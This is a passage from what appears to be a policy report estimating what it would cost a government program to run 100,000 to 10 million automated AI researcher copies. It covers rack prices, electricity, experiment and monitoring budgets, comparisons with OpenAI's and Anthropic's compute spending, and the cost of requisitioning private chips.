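### What a rack costs for a year

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) cites the brokerage Bernstein's estimate that a GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip rack, costs about $5.9 million. That includes $3.4 million for the computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it.

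Epoch AI converts a purchase price into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, the share of the price that an owner must earn back each year to cover wear and the cost of capital. The factor is 0.24 for servers, about what a five-year service life and 7 percent interest would give, and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) implies that a rack draws about 150 kilowatts. In its cost model, Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71 percent of that on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14 percent.

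| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | $3.4 million × 0.24 | $816,000 |
| Physical infrastructure | $2.5 million × 0.13 | $325,000 |
| Electricity | 122 kilowatts on average, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour | $89,000 |
| Total | | $1.23 million |

Epoch AI's full model, which also covers staff, maintenance, land and taxes, comes to $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $1.28 million per rack. The budget below rounds this to $1.3 million, about $2.06 an hour for each chip. The output and cost per token that SemiAnalysis published from its tests of Kimi K2.6 on GB200 chips imply $1.86 an hour, about a tenth less.

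Newer racks cost more, but the yearly cost per gigawatt changes much less. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts the hardware of a GB300 rack at about $5 million, based on purchase orders from August 2026. Foxconn expects a rack of the next generation, Vera Rubin, to cost $9.1 million, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Per gigawatt, Foxconn expects yearly costs of $1.3 billion for electricity and about six times as much for depreciation. The total is about $9.1 billion, compared with $8.5 billion in Epoch AI's model. A program that is budgeting for several generations of chips should therefore plan in gigawatts.

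### Budgets for 100,000, 1 million and 10 million researchers

The standard copy in this budget runs a model like GPT-5.5 with 128,000 tokens of context. It generates 35 tokens per second and spends 77 percent of its time generating, as the recorded coding sessions suggest. OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5.5's size, but if the model costs 3.75 times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6, and cost rises in proportion to size, it has about 120 billion active parameters.

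A million of these copies would need 12,600 racks if they generated text without pausing. With pauses, they use about 9,700, and the budget keeps the other 2,900 in reserve for breakdowns and uneven demand. The range for Claude Fable 5 was 9,000 to 18,000 racks, so the assumed 12,600 is near the middle.

The budget allots each copy 9 H100-equivalents for experiments, as in Dean's forecast for late 2027. It then adds 4 percent on top of everything else for monitoring, the high end of Dean's range of 2 to 4 percent of a company's computing.

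| | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million, lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 120 billion | 120 billion | 120 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens per second while writing | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Duty cycle | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Context length, in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 128,000 |
| H100-equivalents for each copy's experiments | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Racks for copies | 1,260 | 12,600 | 126,000 | 33,600 |
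| Racks for experiments | 5,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 | 55,600 |
| Racks for monitoring | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 3,600 |
| Chips in total | 470,000 | 4.7 million | 47 million | 6.7 million |
| Power for the racks | 1 gigawatt | 9.8 gigawatts | 98 gigawatts | 14 gigawatts |
| **Inference bill per year** | $1.6 billion | $16.4 billion | $164 billion | $44 billion |
| **Experiments per year** | $6.5 billion | $65 billion | $650 billion | $72 billion |
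| **Monitoring per year** | $0.3 billion | $3.3 billion | $33 billion | $4.6 billion |
| **Total per year** | $8.5 billion | $85 billion | $846 billion | $121 billion |

The costs in the first three columns are proportional to the number of copies, so they can be scaled to programs of other sizes. A program with 400,000 copies, the low end of the last section's estimate for half of Berg and Ho's cluster, would pay about $6.6 billion for inference and $34 billion in total.

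The 100,000 copies and their experiments need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025. The million copies and their experiments need 11.7 million, almost twice what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI had combined at that time.

Nobody could supply the chips for the third column, which needs 117 million H100-equivalents, more than the 100 million Dean expected the whole world to have by the end of 2027. The lean version runs 10 million copies on about 17 million H100-equivalents by using a model the size of Kimi K2.6 and giving each copy one chip's worth of compute for experiments. Either choice could defeat the purpose, because the model may be too weak or the experiments too small.

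The monitoring line is less certain than it looks. Dean's rule of thumb is that a model about ten times cheaper than the one it watches checks half of the text, so monitoring costs a twentieth as much as the work. For the million researchers alone, that would be only $0.8 billion. For customers and researchers together in late 2027, monitoring would be about 1 percent of the company's total computing under this rule, but Dean's forecast is 4 percent. The forecast is safer to budget from. If the program wanted a model as expensive as the researchers to check everything, monitoring would cost $16.4 billion, as much as running the researchers.

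### Comparison with the $244 billion program and with labs' spending

Inference for a million copies would cost about 7 percent of the program's yearly spending, which Berg and Ho put at $244 billion. Adding experiments and monitoring brings the cost to 35 percent. For 10 million standard copies, inference alone would cost two thirds of the program's yearly spending, and the total would be three and a half times the program's yearly spending.

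These percentages compare different kinds of spending, because the $244 billion a year is for building, while the costs in the table spread each purchase over the life of the equipment. At $5.9 million each, the 65,000 racks for a million researchers and their experiments would cost $384 billion to buy, a little over half of the $732 billion that Berg and Ho's project spends in three years. A program that had already built their cluster could run all the researchers and their experiments on 43 percent of the cluster.

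Labs' spending on computing is another useful comparison:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | | $433 million |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $6.8 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion planned | Nearly $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports of cloud spending that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) takes the $50 billion figure for OpenAI from testimony by the company's president, Greg Brockman. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

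A million researchers and their experiments would cost $85 billion, about as much as the two companies together now spend on all their computing. A large government program could clearly afford the total for 100,000 researchers, which is about a fifth of Anthropic's spending. But that total is still seven times the $1.2 billion the Department of Energy requested for the office overseeing the Genesis Mission, and the request wouldn't cover even the inference.

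The labs may soon pass these totals. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on computing for AI research in 2028, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic's Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*. If it spends that much, a program that started that year with a million researchers would have a smaller research budget than OpenAI alone.

### Why estimates per researcher differ so much

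This budget implies $16,400 a year for each copy. Earlier estimates were $18,000 from *AI 2027*, $30,000 to $120,000 from reusing a training cluster, and $250,000 or more from list prices. Model size, speed and utilization account for the difference between the *AI 2027* figure and the training-cluster range:

| Change | Effect | Yearly cost per copy |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, late 2027 | | $18,000 |
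| 40.8 trillion parameters instead of 2 trillion | 20.4 times | $367,000 |
| 35 tokens per second instead of 430 | Divided by 12.3 | $30,000 |
| Utilization of 10 percent instead of 40 | 4 times | $120,000 |

The result matches the range almost exactly, but this is partly luck, because the two estimates also differ in chip prices and in the expected work per chip, and those differences cancel.

This budget's closeness to $18,000 is also a coincidence. Dean's copy uses a model about 17 times as large as the standard copy's and writes 12 times as fast. The standard copy has over six times as much context, and its calculation assumes the rack rereads all of it for every request. Dean also assumes a special inference chip that doesn't exist yet.

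The list-price estimate is harder to reconcile. Opus 4.7, whose prices it uses, charges about as much per written token as GPT-5.5 does, and both estimates assume long contexts, 35 tokens per second and a copy that runs all year. Differences in size, speed or hours therefore explain little of the 15-fold gap. Margins and rent explain about a factor of three:

| Change | Effect | Yearly cost per copy |
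|---|---|---|
| Recorded coding sessions at list price | | $250,000 |
| Without a 50 percent margin | Divided by 2 | $127,000 |
| On owned chips at $2.06 an hour instead of rented ones at $3.30 | Divided by 1.6 | $79,000 |
| Unexplained | Divided by 4.8 | $16,400 |

The rental price comes from an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey. Idle chips, unusually high margins on cached input, and a higher overall margin could each account for some of the unexplained factor. Epoch AI's work on Anthropic considers overall gross margins from 40 to 80 percent, and at 80 percent the unexplained factor would shrink to 1.9.

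Some of it may be a real cost that the hardware estimate leaves out. If all of it were, the inference bill for a million copies would be $79 billion and the total about $150 billion. A program should keep some money in reserve for this possibility until it has run a few thousand copies on its own racks and measured the cost.

The still higher estimate of $2.2 million, based on OpenAI's spending, can't be broken down this way because the company hasn't published enough about what its agents use.

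Two budgets that agree on price can look different if one counts copies and the other counts human working years. Each copy works the hours of 4.4 human working years, so $16,400 per copy is the same price as $3,700 per human working year. If "a million researchers" means a million people's hours, about 230,000 copies would cover them, and the inference bill would be $3.7 billion instead of the $16.4 billion for a million copies.

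### Which inputs matter most

The next table shows the budget for a million copies with one input changed at a time. Monitoring stays at 4 percent of the other costs.

| Input | Change | Inference bill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard budget | | $16 billion | $85 billion |
| H100-equivalents for each copy's experiments | 1 to 32 | $16 billion | $25 billion to $257 billion |
| Buying from a lab | List price of $250,000 per copy | $250 billion | $328 billion |
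| Model | Kimi K2.6 to the 40.8-trillion-parameter example | $4.4 billion to $120 billion | $72 billion to $192 billion |
| Service life of the hardware | 7 years to 3 years | $13 billion to $25 billion | $70 billion to $129 billion |
| Renting chips | $3.30 an hour for each | $26 billion | $135 billion |
| Speed | 70 tokens per second | $33 billion | $102 billion |
| Context length | 25,000 tokens | $1.4 billion | $69 billion |

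The cost of experiments affects the total far more than anything about the copies does, unless the program pays list price. A planner with limited time should therefore estimate that cost first, even though it isn't part of the inference bill.

Context length greatly affects the inference bill but has little effect on the total. Keeping the whole context in memory would have a similar effect, cutting the bill for 128,000-token copies to about $6 billion. Quilici and colleagues report reuse rates above 95 percent, so much of that saving should be achievable.

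Doubling the speed adds only about 20 percent to the total cost, because the cost of the experiments stays the same. A small program could easily decide to pay that. Going much faster costs far more per token. In SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi K2.6, a million tokens cost 5.8 cents when about 1,200 requests shared the chips and 70.5 cents when only about 27 did.

The chips' service life depends on how quickly better chips make them not worth running. Epoch AI's figures for one gigawatt are $13 billion a year if the hardware lasts three years and $7 billion a year if it lasts seven. A program racing other labs would probably be closer to the three-year figure, since it would want to replace working chips with faster ones.

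### A fleet with no customers

According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including $2 billion in noncash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Its customers therefore paid for nearly all of its computing, including the computing used for research. A national program closed to customers would have no such income, so Congress would have to fund the whole cost.

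Revenue also helps a company raise money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has signed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its suppliers can expect revenue from future customers to cover those payments, while a supplier to a government program would depend on future Congresses to appropriate the money.

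That matters because short commitments are expensive. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts that quarter, at prices it describes as significantly higher than in its multiyear deals. It also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and xAI plans about 1.4 million for Colossus 2. At this budget's prices, owning all 1.7 million would cost only about $12 billion a year. A program that could commit money for only one year at a time would keep paying premiums like these. The authority to sign multiyear contracts, which the U.S.-China commission recommended, could save a program that rents its chips billions of dollars a year.

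Buying the racks has a different problem, because the payments are uneven. The 12,600 racks needed to run a million copies would cost $74 billion up front. For the next few years, electricity, staff and upkeep would cost only about $2 billion a year, and then the program would have to spend about $43 billion to replace the computing hardware. If Congress looked at the budget in one of the low-cost years, it could easily conclude that automated researchers cost almost nothing.

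A government does have some advantages. It can borrow more cheaply than a company, and at 4 percent interest instead of 7, the racks' yearly capital cost would fall by about a tenth. It also wouldn't pay property tax on its own data centers or a profit margin on each token. Even together, these savings are small compared with the uncertainty about experiments.

### What pooled chips cost

If the government requisitioned private chips without paying, as a project like Berg and Ho's might, the cost would fall on the owners and their customers instead of the budget. The rent the chips could earn is a reasonable measure of that cost. At $3.30 an hour per chip, the racks for a million copies would earn about $26 billion a year, and the racks for their experiments another $104 billion. Rental prices have risen since SemiAnalysis' survey, by about 30 percent in 2026 according to Epoch AI, which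 would raise the $26 billion to about $34 billion.

A lab that lost rented computing would lose more in revenue than the computing's rent. Anthropic took in about $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. If its revenue fell in proportion to its chips, losing $26 billion worth of rented computing would reduce its sales by about $45 billion a year. The loss to the country would be smaller, because the company would also save on other expenses and some customers would find another supplier.

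Finding another supplier would be difficult if the program took most of the chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on expansion in 2026 and that the industry still wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand. Market rent measures what chips are worth to the users who value them least, who would be the first to give them up. A program that took 100,000 chips would mostly displace those users, but one that took millions would also displace users who would have paid far more, so the rent would understate the cost. Berg and Ho acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the effect of this extra demand on prices.

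Many of the displaced users would be businesses other than AI labs. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier labs used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other companies' models or recommended posts and advertisements. Meta's advertising business, which depends on those recommendations, brings in more than $200 billion a year. Taking chips only from the labs would spare these businesses, but it wouldn't supply enough chips for a project of 27 million H100-equivalents, and it would halt work at the companies most able to help build the model.

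A smaller program could avoid much of this harm by buying time on chips when customers don't need them. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has lowered its customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, which suggests that some of its chips are less busy outside those hours. Automated researchers could work at night and stop when customers return. They would get less done in a year, and their stored context would have to move out of fast memory whenever they paused. But the program could try this with a few thousand copies before asking Congress to fund a cluster.
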